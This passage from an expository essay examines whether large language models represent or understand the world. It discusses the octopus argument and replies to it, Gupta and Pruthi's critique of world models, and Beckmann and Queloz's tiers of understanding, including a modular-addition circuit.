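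What the network as a whole models, in the way a scientist's equations model the weather, is a separate question. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, which their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. This could be true even if some vectors are about cities, because a part of a model can represent something different from the whole.

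### The octopus

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A language model learns only from form, meaning strings of text.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. No system can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

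They support the third step with a story. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing, but it has never seen a coconut and has no way to connect the word to one. When the islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus can't give a useful reply.

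The argument is narrower than many of its users assume. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a "language model" as a system trained only to predict strings, which excludes chatbots that have also learned from human ratings and models that process images. Goldstein and Levinstein add that image-processing models have much the same design as text-only ones, so the argument can't show that the design itself prevents representation.

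Other philosophers reject the account of meaning in the second step. Saul Kripke argued that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, because a chain of earlier speakers connects their words to those things. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of the community of speakers. Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name as earlier speakers did, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can have such an intention or needs one.

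Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists.

These replies are about words, so they show less about vectors than they seem to. The words in a printed atlas refer to cities, but the atlas has no internal states that represent those cities. A language model's output could be meaningful in the same way, even if its vectors represented only text.

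Anders Søgaard's 2023 reply, which Williams cites, uses structural correspondence to challenge the third step. If the relations among words mirror the relations among things, the octopus could use those relations to match words to things. The GPT-3 experiment suggests how this might work, because a few examples of reds were enough for the model to locate the blues. But the colour values were numbers in a prompt, so the model was still connecting text with text.

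Structure can also leave ambiguities. An octopus that knew only the distances between towns could draw a map that matched them, but it could not tell whether that map or its mirror image was correct. The true positions of three towns that are not in a straight line would settle this, but the octopus would have to learn them from something other than the distances.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite networks that Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained only on the tokens from a hidden process, which encoded beliefs about that process. This is good evidence that a network can infer unseen structure, but it does not show that the network could determine what the hidden states were, since many different processes could have produced the same tokens.

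The octopus argument therefore shows that text leaves something out, but not that a system can learn nothing about the world from text. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult. The story doesn't specify what happens inside the octopus, and on most theories of content, whether it represents anything depends on that.

### Representing without understanding

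Even if a network's vectors represent the world, the network may not understand what they represent. A thermometer, for example, represents the temperature but understands nothing about heat.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a perfect record of states and how they change would still fall short of human understanding. They reject the idea that having a world model is the same as understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

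One example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether a number is prime, someone adds a row of that many dominoes and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a particular stretch of dominoes falls. Suppose the number is 641 and that stretch never falls. In a model that tracks every domino, the only explanation is that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either. A person who understands the machine would say the stretch stayed up because 641 is prime.

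Gupta and Pruthi also discuss mathematical proofs. In 1990, Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime number that is one more than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily check each step but struggle to understand the proof. Henri Poincaré observed that besides checking each step of a proof, most people want to know why the steps come in that order.

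Gupta and Pruthi's last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that this person would not understand the theory.

One reply is to add "641 is prime" to the world model as another state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we can add any abstract state we like, no failure could ever count against the theory. This is a fair objection to states added after the fact. But a state for primality would not be arbitrary if researchers found a direction for it in the network and showed that changing that direction changes the answers, as Anthropic's researchers did with "spider".

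In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections and divide it into three tiers.

| Tier | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images |
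| State of the world | Separate things, as facts that can change | OthelloGPT's representation of the board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A small network that learned to add on a circle |

In the example of principled understanding, researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sums in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

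The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add two numbers, it combined their rotations, which wrap around the circle automatically. Its score for each possible answer c was roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and the sum runs over five values of k, which set how fast the angle turns. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores the maximum of 1 for every k. The wrong answer 14 scores 0.998 with k = 1 but only 0.44 with k = 20. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the right answer stand out.

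This network meets part of Gupta and Pruthi's demand, because it has replaced a list of facts with a rule that explains them. It doesn't meet Poincaré's demand, since nothing suggests the network could explain why the rule works or why anyone would choose it. The two papers disagree mostly about what to call the lower tiers. Beckmann and Queloz count tracking an Othello board as a kind of understanding, while Gupta and Pruthi would say it falls short of human understanding.

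Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who accepts that a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge but denies that it is about the bridge. The sceptic points out that any network that compresses text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the feature also affects the model's behaviour. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the network uses the feature, but a feature for text about the bridge might have the same effect.

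*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand without having states directed at the world. If so, even if this sceptic is right and a network's vectors represent only human beliefs about bridges, the network could still understand bridges. Conversely, a thermometer can represent the temperature without understanding it.

Even a network that has the right mechanism may not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised phrases to general rules. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions", because mechanisms that respond to the content overrode the circuit.
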